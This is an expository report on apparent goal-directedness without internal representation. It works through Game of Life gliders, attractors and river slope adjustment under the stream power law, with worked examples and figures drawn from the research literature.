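# Gliders and rivers as cases of apparent goal-directedness without internal representation

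## What it means to say that a system has a goal

A process is apparently goal-directed when it moves toward one outcome so regularly that people describe it by that outcome, whether or not anything inside the process represents the outcome. Philosophers and biologists have debated since at least the 1940s which of these processes really have goals. Most of the debate has been about living things, but gliders and rivers, which are not alive, raise the same problem in a much simpler form.

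The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each either live or dead, with a fixed rule that updates them all at once. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape at each step and, after four steps, returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal. On an otherwise empty grid, it repeats this cycle forever. Someone who watches a glider cross the screen will want to say that it is heading for the corner. Similarly, a river rises in the hills, bends around obstacles and comes out at the coast, and it is tempting to say that it is looking for the sea.

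Both sentences are teleological descriptions (from the Greek *telos*, end), which means they describe a process by the end it tends toward. Zerella (2025), in *Teleological Explanations*, treats the river's goal as a metaphor. Rainfall, rock and terrain account for the river's course, which happened to end at an ocean, and no desire in the water to reach the sea produced the river or picked its path. Zerella contrasts this with a person who goes to the refrigerator for food. An explanation of the walk that leaves out the goal is inadequate, because the goal is among its causes.

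People can mean two different things when they say that a system has a goal. Often they are using explanatory shorthand, because it is brief or predicts well, without claiming anything about what is inside the system. For example, a plumber might say that the water in a cellar "wants" to get out through the north wall, which helps the owner work out where to look for damp. People can also make the stronger claim that the system possesses a goal. A system possesses a goal if it has a part or state that specifies an outcome and helps to cause behaviour that brings the outcome about.

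The definition requires a part or state because a future outcome cannot cause anything in the present. The sandwich in the walker's hand at the end of the walk did not pull the walker across the kitchen. If the goal helped cause the walk, it did so through something already present at the start, presumably a state of the walker's brain. The definition does not require a brain, however. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes a robot that moves a vase to a spot specified by a few entries in its memory. A tiny change to those entries would send the vase somewhere else but leave the robot just as capable.

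An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, is used by the system as standing for it, and can be wrong or unfulfilled. The first condition is widely accepted in cognitive science. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes representations as entities within a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, other things. The other two conditions keep the definition from covering too much. The rings in a tree trunk match the tree's age, but a botanist uses that match and the tree doesn't. A state that could never be mistaken would hardly be about anything, which is why the robust notion of representation that Egan discusses in *How to Think about Mental Content* allows for misrepresentation. The walker's memory of where the refrigerator stands can be wrong if somebody has moved it, while the walker's intention to eat can't be wrong in that way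 but can go unfulfilled.

None of this implies consciousness. Okasha, a philosopher of biology who has surveyed the subject, points out that cognitive scientists attribute many representations to organisms and their subsystems that no one is aware of. The relation between having a goal and representing it is less settled. Perhaps any part that specifies an outcome also represents it, or perhaps specifying requires less than representing, so that a thermostat dial could specify an outcome without representing it. This report keeps the two terms separate so that its definitions don't settle the question.

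### States, attractors and a marble in a bowl

The vocabulary so far concerns what is inside a system. A second vocabulary, from mathematics, describes only where a system goes.

A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule that determines which state comes next. If *f* is the rule and *x*ₜ is the state at step *t*, then *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ). A state must include everything that determines the next state. The state of a marble in a bowl includes its velocity as well as its position, because a marble moving through the bottom will climb the far side, but one at rest there will stay put. In the Game of Life, a state is the complete pattern of live and dead cells.

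Friction slows the marble until it rests at the bottom of the bowl, wherever it started. The bottom is an attractor, meaning a state or set of states to which a system returns after small disturbances. *Attractors*, a 1998 introductory page on Principia Cybernetica Web, defines an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave and that contains no smaller region of the same kind. The two definitions agree for the marble as long as "not leave" means not leave under the system's own dynamics, because a hand can always lift the marble out. An attractor can also be a cycle of states, such as the regular swing that the pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into.

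An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in that attractor. For the marble, this is the inside of the bowl, minus any starts fast enough to carry it over the rim. The term is an analogy with drainage basins, where rain falling on opposite sides of a divide runs into different lakes. Principia Cybernetica Web uses this analogy to explain why prediction is easy well inside a basin and very hard near its edge, where a small fluctuation determines which attractor the system reaches.

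A perturbation is a disturbance of a system's state, such as a nudge to the marble, or of its surroundings, such as a tilt of the bowl. Suppose the bowl is filled with honey, so that the marble moves slowly enough for its velocity to be ignored, and its distance from the bottom halves every second. If it starts 8 centimetres out, its distance at successive seconds is 8, 4, 2 and 1 centimetres. If a finger then pushes it back to 6 centimetres, the distances are 6, 3 and 1.5. Each position depends only on the one before it, so the system needs no record of the push to recover from it. The rule refers to the bottom only because it is a convenient place to measure from. The marble moves because of its weight and the slope of the glass beneath it.

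Most philosophical discussion of goal-directed behavior has concerned two features, persistence and plasticity. Persistence means returning to a course toward an end after being pushed off it, and plasticity means reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo, a bacterium and a student. The noise of passing whales draws the torpedo off course, but it turns back toward the ship once they have gone, and it finds the ship whether it was launched from the south or the west. The bacterium keeps returning to its course toward a piece of sugar after small currents deflect it. The student stops to greet a friend and then walks on to the lecture, which she could have reached from the dining hall as well as from her dormitory.

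Many things lack both features. Flint's examples are a satellite, which does not tend to return to its old orbit after a small change of trajectory, and a table of colliding billiard balls, where moving one ball a few inches is likely to lead to a very different final arrangement. The marble has both features because every starting point in the basin leads to the bottom, and a push that leaves the marble inside the basin only gives it a new starting point.

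Definitions of persistence differ in whether they include its cause. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose work in the 1970s made the term standard, held that a persistent system stays on course because of compensating adjustments inside it. Lee and McShea's definition mentions only the return to course. So does the one in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a chapter on McShea's theory that larger surrounding structures direct goal-directed things. Under that theory, goal-directedness does not require intentionality, meaning a mental state about the goal. The definition without a cause suits this report better because it lets an observer establish that a system persists before taking a view on why.

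With the bare wording, though, "has an attractor" means almost the same as "has a goal", and some writers equate the two. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor and holds that persistence and plasticity both follow from this. A system is far from equilibrium when a continuing flow of energy or matter keeps it going. This condition seems to exclude the marble, which ends at rest, but it is much less clear that it excludes a river, which runs for as long as rain keeps falling in the hills.

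### Three kinds of goal talk in biology

"Goal-directed" has no single meaning, even among specialists. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates three contexts in which biologists say "the goal of *x* is *y*".

The oldest sense considered here comes from a mid-twentieth-century debate about living processes that seem to have a purpose, in which Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr were leading figures. In that debate, "goal-directed" describes anything that reliably reaches an endpoint despite disturbance, such as a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, a tadpole developing into a frog, or the body keeping the water content of human blood at about 90 per cent. No one in the debate thought that a tadpole has a mental representation of the frog it will become.

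Researchers in cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, use "goal-directed" much more narrowly, only for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal. An insect that flies toward a light does not meet that standard, though Mayr and Nagel would have counted it as goal-directed. A rat that works its way out of a maze may well meet it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for a reward, then use conditioning to make the reward unappealing, and see whether the rat keeps pressing. If it does, the behaviour is a habit, because it doesn't depend on whether the rat still wants the outcome.

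An animal can have a goal in one of these senses but not the other. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments that Okasha describes found that they follow a simple rule of thumb, in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in the spider's view determines which way it moves at each moment. The spider therefore takes a flexible route to its prey without planning it, although it appears to scan the ground first as if it were doing so.

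The remaining context is evolutionary explanation, where biologists treat an organism's traits as means to survival and reproduction. They say, for example, that swallows migrate because they "want" to escape the cold, or that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. No one intends this to describe what goes on inside a bee, whose nervous system is too simple for that. "Goal" here means the evolutionary function of the behaviour, which is distinct from the end that the behaviour tracks. Freshwater plankton move up and down through the day in response to light. The movement tracks steady light, but natural selection probably favoured it because it helps the plankton avoid predators.

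The evolutionary sense of "goal" does not apply to gliders or rivers. Neither descends from ancestors whose reproductive success shaped it, so neither has traits that serve fitness. The relevant distinction for both is between behaviour that reliably reaches an end and behaviour caused partly by a representation of that end.

### What a reliable course leaves out

Views differ on what, if anything, a system needs beyond a reliable course to have a goal. One possible view is that a sufficiently persistent and plastic course is all a goal amounts to. Others require something further inside the system, such as a particular organisation of its parts, a program or a representation. There may also be no fact of the matter. Okasha takes seriously the suspicion that human observers project goals onto processes that have little in common beyond the reaction they provoke. The call for the *2nd workshop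 on Goal-Directed Behavior in Life and Non-Life* (2025) states that there is no established theory of such behaviour. Its open questions include when it is justified to speak of a goal-directed system within a cellular automaton, the type of grid world that includes the Game of Life.

Watching a process more carefully is unlikely to settle the matter because, as Okasha argues, what it actually does leaves its goal, if it has one, heavily underdetermined. A glider heading for the corner is equally heading for every other cell on the same diagonal, and its motion gives no reason to single out the corner as its goal. An account of goals also has to allow for failure. When a salmon's home stream has dried up, it still makes sense to say where the fish was going, although it never arrives and the place no longer exists. The account has to explain what about the salmon makes this true.

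This is hard to do with an actual salmon, because so much happens inside a fish and so little of it can be observed, so it helps to start with something simpler. The glider exists in the Game of Life, a world with one short rule and two kinds of cell. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* recommends that world for defining ideas like these because it is deterministic and simple enough for explicit definitions, yet rich enough to support goal-directed behaviour. It also has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so anyone who wants one must specify where it is.

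*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) works through every combination of live and dead cells among the 24 that immediately surround a glider. There are 2²⁴ combinations, nearly 16.8 million, for each of the glider's two basic shapes. Nobody could inspect a bacterium this completely. Beer's later paper, *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, uses the glider again as a toy model of a minimal persisting individual.

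Small cases can also be useful without being anything like minds. Some engineered oil droplets move along chemical gradients much as bacteria do. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* denies that the droplets are cognitive but finds them valuable because they do things that researchers had traditionally expected to involve internal representations. A droplet that does these things without an internal representation shows that the behaviour alone does not require one. It does not show that a bacterium or a rat also lacks one, and the same limit applies to anything learned from a glider.

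A river is harder to describe completely than a glider, because no one can list all its states and its bed changes as the water runs over it. But it consists mainly of water, sediment and sloping ground, and hydrologists can measure each of these. We can therefore expect anyone who claims that something in the river specifies the sea to at least say which part does.

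## How a glider moves and what it survives

Every cell in the Game of Life has eight neighbours, including the four that touch it only at a corner. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise it dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise it stays dead. Because all the cells change at once, a cell that has just become live affects nothing until the next step.

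*The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"* (Gardner, 1970) introduced these rules to the public and explained how Conway chose them. He wanted patterns to behave unpredictably. It should not be easy to prove that any pattern grows without limit, though some should appear to, and small patterns should change for a long time before they die out, settle down or start repeating. None of these criteria concerned movement, and the glider was found by accident in 1969, according to the article *Glider* in LifeWiki, an encyclopedia maintained by enthusiasts of the game. Conway's group was tracing a different five-cell pattern by hand when one of them, the mathematician Richard Guy, called the others over to see "a piece that's walking".

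### Four steps by hand

Each cell has coordinates (*x*, *y*), with *x* counted to the right and *y* counted downward. A glider can start from the live cells (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2). In the diagram, # is a live cell and the top left corner is (0,0).

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
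....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

In the first step, (1,0) dies because its only live neighbour is (2,1), and (0,2) dies because its only live neighbour is (1,2). The other three live cells stay live because each has two or three live neighbours. Two dead cells become live because each has exactly three live neighbours. One is (0,1), which touches (1,0), (0,2) and (1,2), and the other is (1,3), just below the middle of the bottom row. The dead cell in the centre, (1,1), stays dead because it touches all five live cells, which is too many.

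The remaining steps work the same way, with two deaths and two births each time:

| Step | Cells that die (live neighbours) | Cells that become live |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) (one), (0,2) (one) | (0,1), (1,3) |
| 2 | (0,1) (one), (1,2) (four) | (0,2), (2,3) |
| 3 | (2,1) (one), (0,2) (one) | (1,1), (3,2) |
| 4 | (1,1) (one), (2,2) (four) | (2,1), (3,3) |

The live cells are now (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3), which are the original five with 1 added to each coordinate. The shape has moved, although the cells themselves are fixed in place. None of the original five stayed live throughout the cycle. Even (2,1), which is live at the start and end, died in step 3 and came back in step 4.

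The first two steps are enough to show why the glider keeps moving forever on an empty grid. After two steps, each starting cell (*x*, *y*) corresponds to a live cell at (*y*, *x* + 1). For example, (1,0) corresponds to (0,2). Geometers call this combination of a reflection and a shift a glide reflection, and Gardner gives it as the source of the glider's name. The rules work identically everywhere on the grid and in mirror image, so the next two steps must repeat the change, taking (*y*, *x* + 1) to (*x* + 1, *y* + 1).

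The rules determine a cell's next state from its present state and the number of its live neighbours, regardless of which side those neighbours are on. They include nothing about motion, gliders or direction. This glider moves down and to the right because of how its five cells are arranged. If we flip the arrangement left to right, it moves down and to the left under the same rules.

The corner a glider seems to be heading for has no influence on it either. An effect can spread by at most one cell per step, a limit Conway called the speed of light, and a glider travels diagonally at a quarter of that speed. If a glider is 100 cells from the corner, its next 50 steps will be the same whether the corner is empty, full of debris or missing.

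The motion depends on the rules, and most rules do not allow it. Cohen (2026), in *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata*, examined all 262,144 rules of the same type as Conway's, which set the neighbour counts that make a dead cell live and those that keep a live cell alive. Only 424 support a glider that starts inside a three-by-three square and repeats within 16 steps. All 424 make a dead cell live when it has three live neighbours, but not when it has two.

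A rule of this type has 18 yes-or-no entries about single cells, one for each neighbour count from 0 to 8 for dead cells and again for live ones. During the cycle above, dead cells have from zero to five live neighbours and live cells have from one to four, so the glider's motion depends on ten of the entries. Changing any of those ten would break the cycle, but the other eight could be set either way, so exactly 2⁸ = 256 rules produce this same glider.

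### Removing one cell

Suppose we delete (1,0) from the starting pattern. That cell was about to die anyway, but it was also one of the three live neighbours that (0,1) needed to become live. Without it, (0,1) stays dead, and the pattern develops differently from then on.

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3
....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     ..#.     .##.     .##.
###.     .##.     .##.     #..#
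....     .#..     .##.     .##.
```

After two steps there is a solid block, two cells wide and three high. The two cells in its middle row have five live neighbours each and die, while one dead cell on either side has exactly three and becomes live. This leaves a ring of six cells called a beehive. Every live cell in the ring has two live neighbours and no dead cell has exactly three, so the beehive stays as it is. Gardner's column reports the same outcome for this four-cell figure.

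A glider that has lost one cell does not repair itself or resume its course. No step works to replace the missing cell. The rules apply to the four remaining cells in the same way whether or not they were ever part of a glider.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, worked out what happens when any single cell near a glider changes state. Only 46 cells can matter: the five live ones, the 17 dead ones that touch them, and the ring of 24 around those. A lone live cell placed further out dies before it can affect anything. Averaged over the glider's phases, 32 of the 46 possible changes (about 70 per cent) turn the glider into something else or erase it. Of those 32, two leave a beehive, two leave a block (a stationary two-by-two square), four leave other small stationary patterns, and 24 leave either an empty grid or something more complicated.

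A single-cell change can turn a glider into another very common pattern, but no single-cell change turns any of the other very common patterns into a glider. Some changes to those patterns do set off a burst of activity that produces gliders along with other debris.

A glider can survive a one-cell change without responding to it. Adding a live cell at (4,4) puts an obstacle directly in the original glider's path. The new cell's only contact with the glider is through the dead cell at (3,3), which now has two live neighbours instead of one and stays dead either way. The new cell has no live neighbours, so it dies in the first step and the glider carries on.

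Changing one cell is the smallest possible disturbance in the Game of Life, and most such changes near a glider destroy it. The glider is therefore not an attractor in the ordinary sense, even if we ignore its position and consider only its repeating cycle of shapes. This fragility is not unusual in the Game of Life. *Resilient Life* (2020) describes tests in which researchers disturbed a large number of self-maintaining patterns in various ways and found that resilience was rare.

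### The glider as a network of processes

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has studied gliders in detail, beginning with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the organisation of living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own boundary and the components that keep the network going. A living cell is the standard example, and Beer treats the glider as a much simpler one.

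In this analysis, a process is the change, or lack of change, in one cell given the states of the cells around it. There are four kinds, all of which occur in the first step of the cycle above, where (1,3) becomes live, (1,0) dies, (2,1) stays live and (1,1) stays dead. One process depends on another when the other's result is among its conditions. For instance, (1,2) dies in step 2 because the births of (0,1) and (1,3) in step 1 bring its live neighbours up to four. Following these dependencies around the whole cycle leads back to processes of the kind we started from, so the network of processes is closed.

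A glider's next shape depends on its 17 adjacent dead cells as well as its five live ones, because a live cell in place of a dead one would change the neighbour counts that determine that shape. Beer therefore defines a glider as the five live cells together with those 17 dead ones, which form its boundary.

An isolated glider has a fairly simple network. The network of a glider with neighbours is more complicated, because what happens at the boundary depends on cells outside it. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives the complete general version, which allows for all possible surroundings. It has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes receive links but lead to nothing further in the glider. They correspond to cells that it sheds as it moves, so the closed part of the network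 has 320 processes.

The glider's internal organisation is much richer than you would expect from the five cells on the screen. It is a network of links that maintains itself. Each link runs from the state one cell has just taken to the state a nearby cell takes next, and none refers to a place the glider will reach later. Whether a network has a goal because it maintains itself is a separate question.

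### Sorting the surroundings

Beer calls the glider's two basic shapes the wedge and the rocket. In the cycle above, the start and step 2 have one shape, and steps 1 and 3 have the other. Each shape can face four ways and comes in left-handed and right-handed versions, so there are 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 configurations. Beer found them by checking all 512 patterns that fit in a three-by-three square.

For each of the 2²⁴ (16,777,216) possible surroundings, he left the rest of the grid empty and recorded whether there was still a glider one step later. The wedge survived in 72,440 cases (0.43 per cent) and the rocket in 22,496 (0.13 per cent). The difference shows that survival depends on the glider's state as well as its surroundings. The same arrangement of nearby cells can destroy a rocket but only perturb a wedge.

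The result is an interaction graph, a diagram with the 16 configurations as its points and an arrow for each way that surroundings can turn one into another. Beer and his co-authors later showed that one can also derive the graph from the process network, without trying the surroundings one by one.

The 2024 paper used the graph to calculate the glider's viability region, the set of all configurations in which a glider still exists. Its configurations have 78 cells: the glider's 22, the ring of 24 around them and a further ring of 32. The outer ring matters because a moving glider takes over cells that used to be outside it, and the states of those cells depend partly on cells further out. Of the configurations with a glider at the centre, the glider persists to the next step in 183,360,743,800,832 and perishes in 143,876,619,822,432,256. The share in which it persists is therefore

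183,360,743,800,832 ÷ (183,360,743,800,832 + 143,876,619,822,432,256) ≈ 0.00127,

or about 0.13 per cent, which is roughly one in 790. That this matches the figure for the rocket is a coincidence. The earlier shares for the two shapes average 0.28 per cent, and the new share is lower because the earlier study left everything beyond the inner ring empty, whereas this one fills the outer ring in every possible way too.

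The 0.13 per cent figure gives every arrangement of the 56 surrounding cells the same weight, so it doesn't measure a glider's chance of surviving in a typical game. About 28 of those cells are live in a typical arrangement, but actual games are much emptier. In Beer's simulations on a 100 by 100 grid, a wide range of random starts eventually settled to a state in which about 2.9 per cent of cells were live. If each surrounding cell were live with that probability, independently of the others, all 56 would be dead 0.971⁵⁶ ≈ 19 per cent of the time, and a glider with nothing around it always persists. That 19 per cent alone is about 150 times the original 0.13 per cent. Live cells actually come in clumps, which should make empty surroundings more common still.

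Crowding does kill gliders, though, as the same simulations show. In a random starting grid where each cell is live with probability *p*, the expected number of gliders per location is 16*p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁷, since there are 16 configurations and each needs five live cells and 17 dead ones. This is greatest at *p* = 5/22, where a grid of 10,000 cells contains about 1.2 gliders on average. Almost all of these are gone after one step. Later gliders form from other patterns as the grid thins out, and their numbers peak after about 60 steps. For most starting densities they then slowly die out, because collisions destroy them slightly faster than new ones form.

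The calculation also covers only one step, which makes gliders look more durable than they are. Beer followed the wedge further in the 72,440 surroundings where it survives the first step, leaving the rest of the grid empty and applying the rules throughout. Only 4,458 of the gliders survived a second step, and 2,241 remained after ten. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer worked out every possible complete life of a glider, but only for very small grids, because the number of cases grows too quickly.

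Beer and his co-authors count any disruption as a glider's death, even if a glider reappears a moment later. They acknowledge that this is partly the observer's choice. If they counted a glider that re-formed immediately as a survivor, the viability region would have a different shape. The choice affects familiar cases. LifeWiki describes kickback reactions, in which two gliders collide and one comes out, and enthusiasts have built devices that reflect gliders onto new paths. In the devices that Beer examined, the original glider breaks up and a new one forms several steps later. By his standard, the glider has been replaced, though someone watching the screen would probably say it had bounced.

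### What happens after a deflection

Some surroundings change a glider's direction without destroying it at any point, even by Beer's strict standard. Of the 72,440 surroundings the wedge survives, 43,008 (59 per cent) reverse its direction. Of the 22,496 the rocket survives, 7,040 (31 per cent) turn it through a right angle. In the remaining cases the glider keeps its heading, though its cycle of shapes often goes out of sequence.

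Live cells can redirect a glider only if they are in at least two separate places around it, so a single stray cell cannot do it. A second glider on an otherwise empty grid cannot either, because it touches the first on only one side.

Once turned, the glider keeps its new heading. In Beer's longer runs, every wedge that lasted more than two steps went through its ordinary cycle from then on, in whatever direction it was then facing. A redirected glider is in one of the same 16 configurations as any other, and it is identical, cell for cell, to a glider that has always travelled that way. Since the rules are deterministic, the two must have the same future on an empty grid. Any trace of the old heading would have to be in the surrounding debris, since the glider itself contains none.

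The glider's 16 configurations form four separate cycles of four, one for each diagonal direction, and on an empty grid no cycle leads into another. Disturbances can move a glider between any two configurations in at most four steps. The glider does not tend to return to any particular direction, so it behaves like Flint's satellite after a nudge. The lack of a record does not explain this by itself, because the marble in honey also kept no record of its push and still returned to the bottom of the bowl.

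The glider therefore lacks persistence. It also lacks plasticity, because if we start the same glider one cell further to the right, it travels along a parallel diagonal and misses the corner that the first one was heading for.

A glider also does nothing to avoid disturbances before they arrive. Cells in the outer ring help determine whether a complete glider will exist after the next step, but they are too far away to affect any of its present 22 cells during that step. Beer and colleagues point out that this conflicts with a common picture in which adaptive organisms detect that they are nearing the limits of their viability and change their behaviour. A glider approaching a block goes through the same four shapes as one with an empty grid ahead of it, until the cells around the block start to change its neighbour counts.

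## How water reaches the sea and how a river's slope adjusts

A glider diverted by debris keeps its new heading, but a river diverted by a landslide usually still reaches the sea. Two separate processes make this happen. Water flows downhill to the sea over days or weeks, and over thousands of years the river changes the slope itself by eroding its bed in some places and building it up in others.

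### Six heights in a row

Gravity pulls water downhill, toward whatever lower ground is next to it. Computer models of landscapes use much the same rule. *Bayeslands* (2018) describes one such model, Badlands, in which water leaves each point by the steepest slope.

Suppose a strip of land has heights of 9, 7, 4, 5, 3 and 0 metres, where 0 is the sea. Rain that falls at 9 metres runs down to 7 and then to 4, where it stops because the ground on either side is higher. If more water keeps arriving, it forms a pond. When the pond's surface rises above 5 metres, water spills over the lower side, runs down to 3 and flows into the sea. If the rain stops before then, the water stays in the pond until it evaporates or soaks away.

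Each step depends only on the heights right next to the water. The sea's height makes no difference until the water reaches the 3, and then only as the height of the next place. If we changed the last height from 0 to 2 or −50, the water would take the same route and fill the same pond first. If we changed it to 4, water would collect at the 3 instead.

Water stops at the pit and the sea because neither has lower ground beside it. Both are attractors unless enough water flows in to fill the pit. Each has a basin of attraction, which here is a literal drainage basin. Rain that lands on the 9, 7 or 4 ends up in the pit. Rain that lands on the 5 or the 3 ends up in the sea, since the steeper side of the 5 faces the coast.

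Some rivers never reach an ocean. The Volga, for example, ends in the Caspian, which has no outlet. *Stratigraphic forward modeling software package for research and education* (2023) presents a program that allows for this by following each channel until the flow dissipates in a basin or meets a low point it cannot get past. Most hollows don't last, though, because sediment settles in them and the overflow cuts down their rims. Geologists call the level below which a river cannot cut its base level. Leopold and Langbein (1962), in *The Concept of Entropy in Landscape Evolution*, regard the sea as the only absolute base level and all others as temporary or imperfect, including a gravel bar that a flood has dropped in a channel.

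Flowing water therefore has both persistence and plasticity. A dam delays it until it overflows, and rain from all over a drainage basin comes out at the same river mouth. Both features result from the shape of the land, which also needs to be explained.

### The slope at which erosion balances uplift

In mountains, many rivers cut into solid rock while movements of the Earth's crust push the rock up. The usual formula for the cutting is the stream power law:

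E = K A^m S^n

Here *E* is the rate at which the river lowers its bed at a given point, *A* is the drainage area (all the land whose runoff passes that point) and *S* is the slope. A larger area supplies more water, and a steeper slope makes it flow with more force. *K* measures how easily the river erodes its bed, and *m* and *n* are exponents that researchers estimate from theory or field data.

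If the rock rises at a rate *U*, the height of the bed changes at the rate *U* − *E*. It stops changing when the two are equal. Setting *E* equal to *U* and solving for the slope gives

S = (U/K)^(1/n) A^(−m/n)

Lague (2014) notes in *The stream power river incision model*, a review of the law, that *m* = 0.5 and *n* = 1 follow from assuming that erosion depends on how fast the water expends energy on the bed and banks. With those values, the balanced slope is *U*/*K* divided by the square root of the drainage area, so four times the area gives half the slope. This is why a river in balance is steep near its source and gentle further down.

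Suppose the rock rises by 1 millimetre a year and *K* is 0.00002 per year. At a point that drains 25 square kilometres, the square root of the area is 5,000 metres, and *K* times that is 0.1 metres a year. The balanced slope is 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, or 10 metres per kilometre. Further downstream, where the river drains 100 square kilometres, the balanced slope is 5 metres per kilometre.

If the slope at the first point is 15 metres per kilometre, the river erodes 1.5 millimetres a year there while the rock rises by 1 millimetre, so the bed sinks by half a millimetre a year and the slope below it becomes gentler. If the slope is only 5 metres per kilometre, the river erodes half a millimetre a year, so the bed rises and the slope becomes steeper. The slope moves toward 10 metres per kilometre from either side, so this balanced slope is an attractor, as the bottom of the bowl is for the marble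 in honey.

### After the sea level drops

A drop in sea level shows how an adjustment spreads along a whole river. Take three points on the bed, 1, 2 and 3 kilometres inland. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *K A*^*m* be 0.1 metres a year at all three, as if they had the same drainage area. In balance, they stand 10, 20 and 30 metres above the sea. The sea then falls by 5 metres, and the river mouth falls with it without moving sideways. Applying the formula to each point gives these heights, in metres above the old sea level:

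| Years after the drop | River mouth | 1 km inland | 2 km inland | 3 km inland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | −5 | 6.8 | 18.7 | 29.6 |
| 20,000 | −5 | 5.7 | 17.0 | 28.4 |
| 50,000 | −5 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 25.6 |
| 100,000 | −5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

At first only the lowest kilometre is steeper than before, so only the lowest point begins to sink. As it sinks, the kilometre above it becomes steeper, so the second point begins to sink. In the end the river again falls 10 metres in every kilometre, and all three points are 5 metres lower.

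The table has only three points, so it blurs what would be a sharp step in a continuous bed. Geologists call such a step a knickpoint. According to Lague, one of the formula's strengths is that it produces knickpoints that travel upstream, as real ones do. When *n* is 1, the step moves at *K A*^*m*, which here is 0.1 metres a year, or a kilometre in 10,000 years. In a real river, the step slows as it moves upstream because the drainage area shrinks.

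A point 3 kilometres inland is therefore unaffected by the new sea level until the slope just below it changes. The formula for the balanced slope does not include sea level, so the sea affects the height of the river's profile but not the slope the point returns to.

Nothing in the river stores the figure of 10 metres per kilometre either. A thermostat has a set point that someone can change without changing the heater or the room. The balanced slope is the slope at which the river erodes its bed as fast as uplift raises it. Changing that slope requires different rock, rainfall, drainage area or uplift, each of which directly affects the erosion or the height of the bed.

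### How well real rivers fit the formula

Where uplift, rainfall and rock are roughly uniform, and rivers seem close to balance, researchers often find that slope is inversely proportional to drainage area raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.6. Where the area is four times as large, the slope is then 44 to 57 per cent as steep, close to the half in the example. However, this tests only the ratio of *m* to *n*, so *m* = 1 and *n* = 2 would also halve the slope. *Influence of river incision on landslides triggered in Nepal* (2025) warns that fixing the ratio at 0.5 can bias results where the landscape has a different ratio.

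Comparing rivers that erode at different speeds gives a separate estimate of *n*. The erosion rates in Lague's compilation run from 0.02 to 14 millimetres a year, a 700-fold range, but steepness, corrected for drainage area, varies only about 25-fold. If *n* were 1, steepness would be proportional to erosion rate and would also vary 700-fold. If *n* is 2, the expected range is the square root of 700, or about 26. The close match is partly luck, because the rivers also differ in rock and climate, but most of the individual datasets also suggest an *n* of about 2.

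The worked example therefore exaggerates how much steeper a river becomes when uplift speeds up, but it gets the direction of the change right, because a steeper slope erodes faster for any positive *n*. The Bagmati in Nepal and the Peikang in Taiwan are a bigger problem for the formula, because their slopes show no clear relation to the rate of erosion. Their channels change in width instead, which the formula leaves out. It also leaves out variations in the flow over time. In the simulations of *Large Eddy Simulation of Plunging Flows in Laboratory-Scale Bedrock Rivers* (2026), water dives toward the bed in pulses where rock walls narrow the channel, which probably adds to the erosion there.

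A river's slope can fall with drainage area in the expected way without the river being in balance. *Basins of attraction on random topography* compared three real landscapes with a mathematically random surface that no river had eroded, and found a similar relation between slope and area on the random surface. Lague points out that researchers who infer balance from a smooth profile with the expected curve have already assumed that the formula holds. Rivers that people have disturbed provide better evidence that slopes adjust.

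### Mackin's graded river

The geologist J. Hoover Mackin collected many such cases. His *Concept of the Graded River* (1948) deals more with rivers that carry large amounts of gravel and sand than with rivers that cut into rising rock. Such a river is graded, or in balance, when its slope gives the water just enough speed, averaged over years, to carry away all the sediment that arrives from upstream.

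If more sediment arrives than the water can carry, some of it settles. This builds up the bed and steepens the slope downstream, so the water speeds up until it can carry the whole load. If less arrives, the water picks up material from the bed, and the slope becomes gentler.

Dams have tested both halves of this account. A reservoir traps sediment, so the water released from it has little to carry, and the Rio Grande cut down into its bed below the Elephant Butte dam in New Mexico. Above the dam, the still water of the reservoir acts like a raised sea level. The river slows as it approaches and drops sediment, first near the reservoir and then farther upstream. At San Marcial, near the head of the reservoir, the channel rose by at least 10 feet after 1916, and silt buried most of the town site. Heavier sediment loads from tributaries probably contributed to the rise in the valley.

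A graded river can be steep. The Shoshone in Wyoming falls more than 30 feet per mile (about 6 metres per kilometre) and rolls boulders 8 to 12 inches across along its bed. Similar streams cut quickly into rock on much gentler slopes, yet the Shoshone spent long periods cutting sideways instead, leaving terraces more than half a mile wide. Mackin attributes this to the boulders that kept coming from the mountains upstream. On a gentler slope, the water would have dropped them, and they would have built the bed back up. Mackin explains the steep slopes of some tributaries of the Columbia River in the same way, and adds, as a deliberate exaggeration, that those slopes would have stayed the same even if the ground beneath had been cream cheese.

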